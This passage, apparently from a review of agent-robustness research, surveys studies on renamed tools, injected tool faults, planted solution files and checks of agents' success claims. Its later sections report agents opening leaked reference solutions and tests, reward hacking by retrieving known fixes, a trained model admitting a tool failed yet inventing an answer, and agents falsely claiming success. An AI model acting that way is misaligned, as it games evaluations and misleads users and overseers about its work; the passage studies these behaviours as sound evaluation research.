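An agent's expectations may also come from training. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned on recordings of successful runs. Before the run began, the researchers renamed the actions in 16 environments, using either synonyms, such as "press" for "click", or meaningless symbols. They kept the descriptions of what each action did, so an agent could still learn the new names by reading them.

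Some of the fine-tuned agents did very badly when the action names changed. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, AgentLM-70B scored 50.2 with the original names, 2.3 with synonyms and 0 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such fine-tuning, did slightly better with the new names than with the old ones. In one WebShop run, a fine-tuned agent kept writing "click" even though the feedback repeatedly listed only "find" and "press" as valid actions.

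Other models without the fine-tuning were mostly stable, but there were exceptions. For example, GPT-5-mini's score on WebShop fell from 36.2 to 1.3 when symbols replaced the names. The fine-tuned models are old or small, and the AgentLM family is based on Llama 2, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents.

To measure the habit more directly, Gu and colleagues offered each action under both its original name and a synonym. For each of K tasks, they counted how often the agent used the original (n_o) and the synonym (n_s), and defined interface reliance as

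IR = exp( (1/K) Σ log[(n_o + 1) / (n_s + 1)] )

A value of 1 means no preference. AgentLM-70B scored 9.91 in the household game ALFWorld, a strong preference for the names from its training. It scored only 0.93 in WebShop, even though renaming had nearly wiped out its performance there. A test that keeps the old name working can therefore miss a serious problem that appears when that name stops working.

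This suggests an additional control for a mid-task rename. If an agent keeps calling the old name, the tester can repeat the run with the new name from the start. An agent that still uses the old name must have learned it in training, so clearing its transcript or notes won't help.

### Altering how the world behaves

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, changed what actions did but kept the actions' names the same. Their agents moved around a grid, seeing only the 5 × 5 area around them, and had to collect three keys and open a door within about 200 steps. Every 25 steps, the environment could switch to a mode in which movement was more or less reliable and used more or less energy. Every 50 steps, the agent was moved to another location. At step 100, the agent's abilities changed, so that it might slip more often or use more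 energy to look around. Hazards could also spread, and some observations were wrong.

In 50 episodes on a 6 × 6 grid, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 50% of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash 48%, GPT-5 mini 34% and Qwen3-235B 2%. On a 10 × 10 grid, the first four models succeeded 26–38% of the time and Qwen3-235B never succeeded.

It is hard to know how much of this difficulty comes from the changes. The main experiment has no matching runs in a stable world, so the puzzle itself may account for many of the failures. Most successful runs were also short. On the smaller grid, the four better models took an average of 23 to 43 steps when they succeeded, so many of those runs must have ended before the first relocation, let alone the change at step 100. A shift could also appear in the environment's event log, which makes it easier to notice.

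The researchers varied four factors one at a time, with everything else switched off. But they ran only five episodes per setting, so a single episode changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. GPT-5.2 succeeded almost every time when the environment relocated it every ten steps, and did worse at some intermediate intervals. The researchers suggest that frequent relocation may have helped it explore, but samples this small can't establish that.

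### Alterations in place from the start

Several larger studies alter the tools or instructions before the agent begins. The agent then has no earlier experience to unlearn, but it may still have to notice that the information it received is wrong.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) compared ten models' performance on clean and altered versions of 50 tasks. Half the tasks came from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and half from Toolathlon, which uses everyday software. The researchers altered the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. In each case they removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, which gave twelve altered versions per task. On average, scores fell by 22% of their original value on APEX-Agents and 26% on Toolathlon. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6,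 Claude Opus 5 from 81.0 to 68.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 88.0 to 47.0.

For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, giving a tool a false description lowered success by 21 points, compared with about 5 points for removing a tool and 4 for adding a fake one. Xu and colleagues point out that a tool with a false description still runs without an error, so the agent gets no clear signal that it has misunderstood the tool. The comparison uses only about 20 cases of each kind, and the tasks differ between groups.

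They also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the clean one. In 27, the model never wrote that anything might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that its input had been altered. In 13, its first error was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward. This sample leaves out every run in which the model noticed the problem and recovered, so it can't show how often that happens. Some of the 30 may also have failed by chance, since the model attempted each version only once.

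*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 short tasks with 22 kinds of alteration. Typing errors and rewordings lowered scores by less than 5 points. Misleading information about the tools, such as a name that falsely suggested a fast or cheap option, lowered them by about 40, and an error message in reply to the first call lowered them by about 30. Larger models were not consistently more robust, but all the models except OpenAI's o4-mini had 32 billion parameters or fewer.

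One of the benchmark's error messages reports that a parameter is no longer valid, which resembles a real change to a tool. But the benchmark appears to reward the agent for repeating its original call and to count a changed argument as a mistake. Repeating the call makes sense after a timeout, but an agent that believed this message ought to change the call. The benchmark therefore measures persistence after an error better than it measures adaptation.

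Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reached a much more favourable result. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on web research and customer service tasks. In one condition, they injected faults such as failed calls with a probability of 20%. In another, they changed the format of the tools, for example by using different naming conventions or date formats. They scored robustness as

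R = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1)

and most models were close to the maximum of 1 in both conditions.

Differences in the tests could explain much of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues made every first call fail and scored only the next attempt, mostly with small models, whereas Rabanser and colleagues used stronger models that had many steps to recover. The format changes also preserved the meaning of the results. An agent that reads "5 March" where it expected "03/05" has little to correct, but one that mistakes cases for bottles believes the wrong quantity. Rabanser and colleagues warn that they covered only a subset of the changes agents meet in practice, and they call for benchmarks that introduce new API versions.

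None of these papers tests Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models. The newest models tested in ScrambleToolBench, the most thorough test of changes during an episode, are Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. Toh and colleagues have published their code, so others can run it on newer models. Their drift condition uses only meaningless tool names, so a condition in which tools with ordinary names swap functions would be a useful addition.

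## Injecting tool faults with and without an error message

A tester can also leave the tools as they are and make a single call go wrong. In the wholesaler example, the stock tool might time out at product eleven and return an error message, or it might return 300 with no error message when the warehouse holds 480 bottles. Either way, the agent lacks the right number. Comparing how agents respond to the two faults shows whether they check what a tool returns or mainly react to error messages.

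### Building the test

Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated services, such as a file system and a trading account, run as ordinary Python objects. A wrapper between the agent and these objects normally forwards each call and returns the result, but once per run it injects one of four faults.

| Fault | What the agent receives | In the stock example |
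|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error | "get_stock" times out once |
| Missing tool | An error | "get_stock" is no longer available |
| Schema drift | An error | "get_stock" rejects the argument "product" as unknown |
| Silent corruption | A well-formed but wrong result | "get_stock" returns 300 instead of 480 |

The corruption changed a number by 20–60%, dropped an item from a list, or replaced a field. *RITE* (2026), which tests online-shopping agents, also uses near-identical products and out-of-date values. These are probably harder to spot than a number that is far off.

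The wrapper changes the returned value but not the underlying state. If it changed the warehouse as well, 300 would be the correct answer and the agent would have no error to notice. Because the state is unchanged, an agent that doubts the number can call the tool again and get the right one.

The fault fires at the first suitable call at or after step T/2, rounded down, where T is the number of user messages in the task. A missing tool or a renamed argument affects only one tool, so those faults fire only when the agent calls it. They fired in 71% and 74% of runs, compared with 99% for timeouts and 97% for corruption. Kraishan excluded the runs in which no planned fault fired, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. Timeouts and corruption both fired at a median of step 2, so they give the fairest comparison between a failure with an error message and one without.

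A tester can instead make every call fail with a fixed probability, as Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, did. This is more like an unreliable service, but longer tasks then meet more faults. If each call fails with probability p, a run of n calls meets at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

At Gupta's medium setting, each call has a 17.5% chance of a fault, so a run of two calls has a 32% chance of at least one fault and a run of five has a 62% chance. The overall success rate therefore includes many runs with no injected fault.

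Kraishan scored four outcomes separately. An agent noticed the fault if its next message treated the result as a problem. It replanned if its next action used a different tool or different arguments. It recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. It repeated itself if it called the same tool at least three times in a row after the fault.

### What the agents noticed

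The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a reasoning version and an "instruct" version that answers without a separate reasoning phase. They are much less capable than the strongest current models. Each model attempted every task twice with each fault and twice without a fault, and the two Claude versions repeated the whole set with an extra line in the prompt.

| Condition | Treated as a problem | Recovered | Extra steps |
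|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Schema drift | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents treated 91.3% of failures with an error message as a problem, compared with 58.8% of failures without one. The three faults that produced error messages require different responses, yet agents noticed them at almost the same rate, which suggests that the error message itself prompted the reaction.

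The figure for quiet failures has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 46% to 71%, because results varied a lot between tasks. Agents may also have missed some corrupted values because they had no way to recognise them as wrong. An agent can tell that a fuel level is wrong if it exceeds the tank's capacity, but a stock count of 300 looks fine unless something else in the transcript contradicts it.

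A language model decided whether each agent had noticed. It saw one call, the result and the agent's next message, without knowing whether there had been a fault. To check these labels, Kraishan labelled 100 runs by hand. On the 92 that both had labelled, they agreed 85.9% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

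Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, about 55%. Kappa was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is high enough to support a gap of 32 points, but the two disagreed on about one run in seven, so small differences between models are less reliable. An earlier scheme with a third label, for agents that noticed an anomaly and explained it away, reached a kappa of only 0.47, and Kraishan dropped it.

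At these rates, an agent's remarks would be a poor way to detect quiet failures if such failures are rare. If one result in 100 is wrong without an error message, only about 2% of flags (6 of every 271) would be right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 26.8% to about 0.6%.

One in 100 is a guess, but recorded data suggest it may be close. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), an automatic checker flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. Some of those flags may be wrong, and the checker caught fewer than half of the faults in a separate test.

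The 2% is also only an illustration, because some of the remarks behind the 26.8% were probably justified. Kraishan left out the fault-free runs in which the call under review returned a genuine error, such as a failed login (agents acknowledged these errors 90% of the time). But in the remaining runs, an agent may have been reacting to an earlier error, or to a real problem revealed by a successful call, such as an account without enough money.

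### Reasoning models noticed less and replanned more

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with the instruct model from the same family on the same task and fault. Across 450 pairs, the reasoning models noticed the fault 9.3 percentage points less often and replanned 10.4 points more often. They recovered 2.4 points less often, a difference well within chance. The differences were largest for Qwen3, where the reasoning model noticed the fault 16.6 points less often and replanned 17.8 points more often.

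Kraishan suggests that the extra reasoning helps a model find another action more than it helps the model check a value. However, the study's measures could produce the same pattern. A reasoning model may spot the error while thinking and then correct its call without mentioning the error, which the study counts as replanning without noticing. Replanning is also an odd measure for quiet failures. An agent that accepts the wrong stock count and places the order has changed its action, so it counts as replanning. After a timeout, however, repeating the same call is often the right response.

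Three pairs of models are too few to conclude much about reasoning models in general, and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so they never ran. The result is still a reason to test a reasoning model under faults before assuming it will be more careful. More reasoning helped agents find tools whose names had changed, but in that case the agents had already detected that a tool was missing and were searching for it.

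### Measuring recovery against repeated clean runs

The recovery rate after a timeout was 59.6%, close to the baseline of 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. Without that baseline, the timeout would seem to have done serious damage. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The baseline varied from 41.7% to 84.4% between models, so a tester needs to measure it for each one.

Recovery is a poor guide to whether the agent noticed the fault. Agents that noticed recovered in 55.6% of runs, and those that didn't recovered in 55.7%. This comparison pools all the faults, and corruption was both the hardest to notice and among the least harmful to the final state. Among runs with the same fault, agents that noticed recovered somewhat more often, but the link weakened once Kraishan also controlled for the model. *Outcome Monitors* gives another reason not to rely on the final score.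 Corrupted values spread in roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of the runs where they spread still passed.

Agents called the same tool three or more times in a row after 12.5–22.2% of faults. Some tasks need several calls in a row to one tool, and Kraishan didn't count how often this happened in clean runs, so the figures lack a baseline. Exact repeats, with the same arguments, occurred in less than 2% of runs.

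Gupta's results also suggest that agents cope well with brief faults that return an explicit error. In 80 runs per fault type, agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 79 times with timeouts and 75 times with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but a difference of four runs could be chance. A simple ReAct agent recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors, and one that also wrote reflections on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. That difference could be chance too. The tasks were easy, the models are old, and the study doesn't measure whether agents noticed the faults.

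### When a warning helps

Kraishan added a line asking the Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected, but this made almost no difference to how often they noticed faults. The noticing rate rose by 0.6 percentage points in the instruct model and 2.5 in the reasoning model, both within chance, and fell from 60.6% to 59.6% for quiet failures.

An earlier study, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. It gave models arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a broken calculator's answer, which had a wrong digit, the wrong sign or the wrong order of magnitude. GPT-3.5 solved up to 85% of the problems without a calculator but only 23% with the broken one, because it tended to copy the wrong number. When it reasoned step by step, a short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong and needed checking raised its accuracy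 from 46% to 81%. GPT-4, which had relied on the calculator less, improved only from 86% to 89%.

The disclaimer also made the smaller models suspicious of correct answers when Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject the calculator's output. Measuring accuracy only on broken tools would not have shown this.

Kraishan's explanation for the difference is that the models in *Tools Fail* judged one output on request, whereas an agent has to notice an anomaly while carrying out a plan. That may contribute, but another part of *Tools Fail* suggests it isn't the full explanation. Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge single outputs from a household robot's action planner and object detector. With step-by-step reasoning, the disclaimer changed the models' F1 scores, which combine missed errors and false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100, by no more than two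 points, even though these models were also judging on request.

The model can do the arithmetic without the tool, but the wholesaler's agent can't determine by reasoning how many bottles are in the warehouse. It needs a clue in the result or a second source.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Tools Fail* that a warning can help in the middle of a task if the result contains a clue that it is wrong. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that use simulated tools for work such as booking travel and looking up prices. When a tool fails, it returns either an error or a corrupted result, and the fault either disappears on a retry or persists. A language model generated corrupted results that common sense could expose, such as a negative price, a total that didn't match the list below it, or weather for the wrong city.

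The study compared a standard prompt with a longer one that warned of faulty tools. The longer prompt told the agent to check that fields were present and values made sense, and to stop and report if no available tool could complete a step. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when a retry would clear the fault.

| Model | No fault | Error, standard prompt | Error, warning | Corruption, standard prompt | Corruption, warning |
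|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 60 | 65 | 7 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 | 76 | 6 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 68 | 71 | 12 | 26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76 | 60 | 66 | 8 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57 | 37 | 44 | 10 | 9 |

The standard results for corruption are strikingly low, given that calling the tool again would have fixed the problem. The warning raised Gemini's success rate more than sixfold but did not raise MiniMax-M2.7's. Kraishan's null result comes from two versions of one model, so it might be due to that model as much as to the wording.

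Even with the warning, agents recovered from about 81% of temporary errors but only 28% of temporary corruptions. These figures don't measure how often agents noticed a fault. In one run that Zhu and colleagues describe, the agent recognised that a tool kept returning corrupted data but used the value anyway. Zhu and colleagues also used the longer prompt only in runs with faults, so the study can't show whether that prompt made agents reject correct results.

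Whether an agent notices a wrong value seems to depend more on clues that the value is wrong than on instructions to check it. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found that when a database returned a wrong but plausible count, 72.3% of answers were wrong with a checklist and 74.0% without one. A tester who wants to know whether a prompt helps should therefore try it with several kinds of wrong value. The stock tool could return −5 bottles, which is impossible; 900 when it had just reported 300 and nothing has arrived; or a plausible number that only a second tool can contradict. Running the same prompt without faults would show how many false alarms it adds.

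### Training agents on failures

Increasing model size alone may not solve this. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with about 18 points more success on tasks without faults, but only 5 points more recovery from faults. The comparison is rough because the models come from four developers and differ in more than size, but it suggests that agents may need to practise on tools that fail.

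To study how ordinary training affects the response to faults, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on simple lookup and calculation tasks. One version learned by imitating recordings of successful runs. The other learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers but not reports that a task was impossible. When a necessary tool then failed and no alternative existed, the imitation-trained version tended to answer as if the call had worked. The reinforcement-learning version's output often stated that the tool was unavailable but gave a made-up answer anyway. This version had detected the failure, so a better error message wouldn't have helped.

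Longer training also made both versions worse at responding to empty results, the quiet failure in this study. But the version trained by reinforcement learning did much better when it received a message with an instruction to use another tool. The imitation-trained version often took such a message to mean that its call had succeeded, probably because its training recordings contained only successful calls.

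Lv and colleagues then replaced 30% of the imitation data with altered recordings, including some where the agent corrected course after a redirection and some where it stopped after a fatal error. After 800 training steps, the share of impossible tasks that the model declined rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. Its accuracy on tasks with a redirection went from 45.3 points below its score on ordinary tasks to 5.3 points below.

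Training on one kind of failure mostly didn't help with the other, so developers can't assume that such training will carry over. When trained only on the redirection examples, the model followed redirections but declined just 1.7% of impossible tasks. When trained only on the fatal errors, it declined 99.2% but still did badly on redirections. The published results for this method don't cover empty or corrupted tool output, so its effect on failures without an error message is unknown.

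In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on more than 50,000 recordings with injected failures and recoveries. During a run, their system also looks up the most similar failure in a collection of about 55 examples and applies the matching remedy. Gemma-3-12B's recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.68% with the lookup, but only to 61.4% without it. GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the recoveries and graded the results, so performance with real tools could differ. The lookup also starts only after an error is detected, so the system has no failure to look up if the stock tool returns 300 and nothing marks it as wrong.

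## Placing unexpected but useful information in the environment

When an agent does badly after a fault, it may have noticed the problem but been unable to recover. A tester can rule out this explanation by leaving the agent something helpful instead of introducing a fault. In the wholesaler example, the folder with the product codes could also contain a file called "correct_orders.csv", listing the right order for all thirty products. The file contradicts the plan's assumption that the agent has to work out the orders itself, and the agent can open it with one command. If the agent lists the folder and carries on subtracting, difficulty recovering can't explain why it didn't use the file.

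### Solution injection

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on three benchmarks that come with reference solutions. Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified contains bugs in real software, and AppWorld contains everyday jobs, such as sending messages, in simulated apps. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, the researchers put the complete solution in a file called solution.sh, which appears in an ordinary listing of the agent's working directory. AppWorld agents had instructions to read a help page before starting, so the researchers added a "solution" command to that page, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

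Each agent attempted each task ten times. A run counted as a discovery if one of the agent's commands made the solution's file name or documentation appear in the transcript. It counted as an interaction if a command referred to the file or called the solution command. Counting discoveries separately distinguishes agents that never listed the directory from those that ignored what they saw there.

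Discovery@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task discovers the solution, and interaction@k is the same for interactions. If c of n attempts did so, the estimate for that task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C again counts the possible choices, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts missed. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n. An agent that opened the file in three of ten attempts scores 0.30 for k = 1 and 0.92 for k = 5.

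The table gives the results for k = 1 as percentages. The last column divides interactions by discoveries.

| Benchmark | Model | Saw the solution | Opened or called it | Share of sightings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 46 |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 63 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A, fine-tuned | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 18 |
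| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 11 |
| SWE-Bench | Command A, fine-tuned | 93.9 | 14.8 | 16 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| AppWorld | Command A, fine-tuned | 90.8 | 6.3 | 7 |

The gap between seeing the solution and using it is widest on AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, saw the documentation in 97.54% of runs and called the command in 0.53%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solution in most runs. On Terminal-Bench, this holds only for gpt-oss-120b, which opened the file in 46% of the runs where it saw it (37.1/81.2). The other two models opened it in about 63% of the runs where they saw it.

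The same model often opened the file in one attempt at a task but not in another. Over ten attempts, gpt-oss-120b opened it at least once on 82.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. The file's name made little difference. On SWE-Bench, agents opened SOLUTION.sh in 8.4% of runs and SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7.0%.

The researchers counted an interaction when the agent's commands contained the solution's name, which does not exactly measure whether the agent used the solution. Deleting the file would count, but reading every file in the directory with a wildcard might not. Success rates give a rough check on use. With the solution present, gpt-oss-120b's success rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench but only from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench, though it opened the file in 17.4% of SWE-Bench runs. On AppWorld, success rose by 2.6 points, but the few runs that called the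 command can explain at most about half a point of that, and the rest is probably chance.

### What changed how often agents opened it

On SWE-Bench, agents opened the solution less often when they had a file-editing tool as well as a command line (bash). With the editor, the share of times gpt-oss-120b opened the solution after seeing it fell from 18% to 9% in the SWE-agent harness and from 18% to 11% in the Terminus harness. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with a dedicated editor starts editing straight away instead of examining its surroundings.

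Removing the editor would still not be worthwhile. On the unmodified SWE-Bench tasks, gpt-oss-120b in SWE-agent solved 50.8% with the editor and 5.8% without it. The researchers' claim that the settings that make agents most curious are also the best for ordinary performance therefore fits their results for prompts but not for tools.

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened the file much more often at higher reasoning effort. Among runs in which it saw the file, it opened it in 17.65% at low effort, 36.68% at medium and 45.69% at high. On AppWorld, it almost never called the command at any effort level.

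Prompts that encouraged exploration also helped. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b opened the file in 23.1% of all Terminal-Bench runs. An instruction to explore first raised this to 29.3%, and a further instruction to investigate every file before starting the task raised it to 37.1%. The main Terminal-Bench results, including the 46% figure, use this last prompt, so even when told to investigate every file, the agent did not open the file in over half of the runs where it saw the solution.

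The timing of a reminder seems to matter more than its presence. A standing instruction to reflect on every result added only about one point to the effect of the exploration prompt, and Kraishan's instruction to check every call had similarly made almost no difference. But when the harness added a reminder, just after the solution first appeared, to consider whether anything observed so far could be relevant, the interaction rate rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. A deployed harness usually can't do this, because it would have to identify which observation is important. When instructed to find and run the file, the agent did so in 95% of runs and solved 81.7% of the tasks, so it was able to use the solution.

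The evidence on training is mixed. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Cohere's Command A separately on three sets of tasks, and argue that narrow training suppresses curiosity. On AppWorld, the version trained only on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2% of them, against 34.5% for the version trained on a broad range of terminal tasks, but it called the solution command about half as often after seeing it. On Terminal-Bench, the AppWorld version opened the solution file less often overall, but only because it found the file less often; both versions opened it about 63% of the time once they had seen it. On SWE-Bench, the version trained on software repairs opened the solution more often than the broadly trained one.

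The researchers suspect that agents learn from recordings in which tool results always fit the plan. They also kept only the shortest successful recording of each task, which may have removed useful detours. They tried three kinds of training meant to make agents respond to the unexpected, including one that removed files partway through a task and put them back later, but none raised the interaction rate.

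### Overlooking a solution or declining it

An agent might see the solution but not open it because it suspects a trap or thinks opening it would be cheating. The agent would then have noticed the solution without using it, which a user might well prefer.

To test this, Engländer and colleagues took the runs in which the agent saw the solution but never opened it, and had GLM-4.7 read the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each sighting. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning did not mention the solution in about 97% of these runs for gpt-oss-120b and 99% for GLM-4.7. But on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in half of them. In 44.6% of these runs it mentioned the file without planning to open it, in 4.9% it said it preferred its own approach, and in 0.6% it planned to open the file but never did.

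gpt-oss-120b either mentioned the solution or opened the file in about 73% of the runs where the solution appeared. So on this benchmark, it overlooked the file much less often than the interaction rate suggests. But a mention can be superficial. In one AppWorld run, the agent listed "solution" among the available apps, between "simple_note" and "splitwise", and went straight on to the phone app.

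The classification also had no category for concerns about cheating, so an agent that thought the file was off limits might have been counted with those that preferred their own approach or those that mentioned the file and moved on. An agent can also decline to use the file without writing down why. The researchers argue that more reasoning wouldn't make deliberate avoidance rarer. This is reasonable for gpt-oss-120b but may not hold for models trained more strongly against cheating.

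A test of cheating with almost the same set-up provides better evidence on such models. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) placed the reference solution and the tests for each of 89 tasks in a folder called "admin", with a note that these files were for validating the benchmark. They counted opening the files as misconduct, whereas Engländer and colleagues had counted it as curiosity. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent accessed the solution or the tests.

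| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended shortcuts | Told not to access solutions or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 7.0 |

The folder was equally easy to find in every condition, so the drop shows that these agents can choose not to use a solution when they believe they shouldn't. It doesn't explain why most agents also didn't open the files in the runs without a warning. Roth and colleagues recorded when an agent opened the files but not whether it had seen the folder, so some of those agents may never have seen it.

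The agents' written reasoning shows that they responded differently to finding a solution. Kimi K3 wrote "JACKPOT!" and used the reference solution to check its own work. Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the solution, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. In another task, after a warning about leaks, it consulted the reference method but tried to avoid the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, after the vaguer warning, said it would avoid "leaked labels". Gemini 3.1 Pro considered whether applying the solution would break the rule and decided that it was legitimate.

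An agent may also not open a solution because it doesn't think it needs one. Roth and colleagues found that agents accessed the files more often on harder tasks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in most of the text games they studied in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to recover the text of a news ticker from a video. Early in the run, the agent noticed the answer in a leaked copy of the text, but it still tried to extract the words from the video. It submitted the leaked text several turns later, only after its own attempt scored 0.368 for similarity, far below the required 0.85.

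### Stronger models and a cleaner test

Engländer and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A, none of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. Some newer models search for existing solutions. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the code-editor company Cursor, describes an automated audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which uses bugs that developers have already fixed. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web. Removing the repository's history and restricting internet access lowered Opus 4.8's success rate from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6's rate fell by less than one point.

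Most of these agents were looking for an answer they expected to exist, so the audit provides little evidence of whether they notice what they aren't looking for. Jain describes one exception, an agent that tried to reproduce a reported bug in the program jq and couldn't, because the installed version already contained the fix. The agent concluded that someone had solved the problem and began searching for the solution. It had registered a result that contradicted its expectation and changed its plan, although this counted as cheating on the benchmark.

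A tester could distinguish agents that overlook the information from those that decline to use it by varying only the permission they are given. One prompt would allow the agent to use anything it finds, and the other would not mention permission. If agents that had seen the file used it more often when given permission, some of those without permission had probably been declining to use it. The tester could also plant information that nobody would regard as cheating, such as a note from a colleague that the stock tool can return all thirty counts in one call. After the run, the tester could ask a copy of the agent which files might have helped. If the copy names the right file, the agent may have noticed it during the run, but the question could also have prompted the copy to look back through the transcript.

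In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) cite the solution-injection results as evidence that current agents don't measurably improve their predictions from what they observe. The results don't establish this, because leaving a file unopened doesn't show what an agent would have predicted. The paper also proposes a test that avoids the question of cheating, in which an agent predicts, before and after a controlled set of observations, how its environment will respond to certain actions. If its errors fall by more than those of an agent that didn't receive the observations, it has learned from them, whatever it then does.

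## Checking claims of success against the environment

An agent's user often reads only the final message. If that message claims that the work is done but the state of the environment contradicts it, the run is a false success. Counting false successes tests the last step, truthful reporting, without inferring what the model noticed during the task.

### Comparing the claim with the final state

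The tester needs two records of each run. One is the final state, which comes from a database or a unit test (a small program that checks for a specific result). In the wholesaler example, a script could add each product's stock to the bottles on order and check that the total is 500. The other record is the agent's claim, which comes from its closing message or from a status field that it fills in. The tester then sorts the failed runs by what the agent claimed. Suppose product eleven ends up with 940 bottles:

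| Closing message | Label |
|---|---|
| "All thirty products are now at 500 bottles" | False success |
| "I couldn't confirm the unit for product eleven" | Honest failure |
| "I have placed the orders" | Ambiguous |

The tester must not rely on the agent's own words to decide whether the task succeeded. Otherwise an agent scores better for sounding confident, and the measure misses the runs it is meant to find. Similarly, if a detector's training labels depend on phrases in the agent's closing message and the detector reads that message, it may learn to spot the phrases instead of the failures.

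Successful runs are worth checking too, because an agent can fail to report a success. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical surroundings, found that InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but didn't report it in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only four episodes.

### False successes in customer service

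In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 public recordings from tau2-bench, where agents handle simulated customers' requests about flights, shop orders and phone service. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A run succeeds if the environment ends in the expected state, and 1,730 runs failed.

Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. "Successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. Messages with both or neither were classed as ambiguous. In a check of 200 unambiguous cases, human labels agreed with the phrase-based labels 91.5% of the time.

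| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10% |
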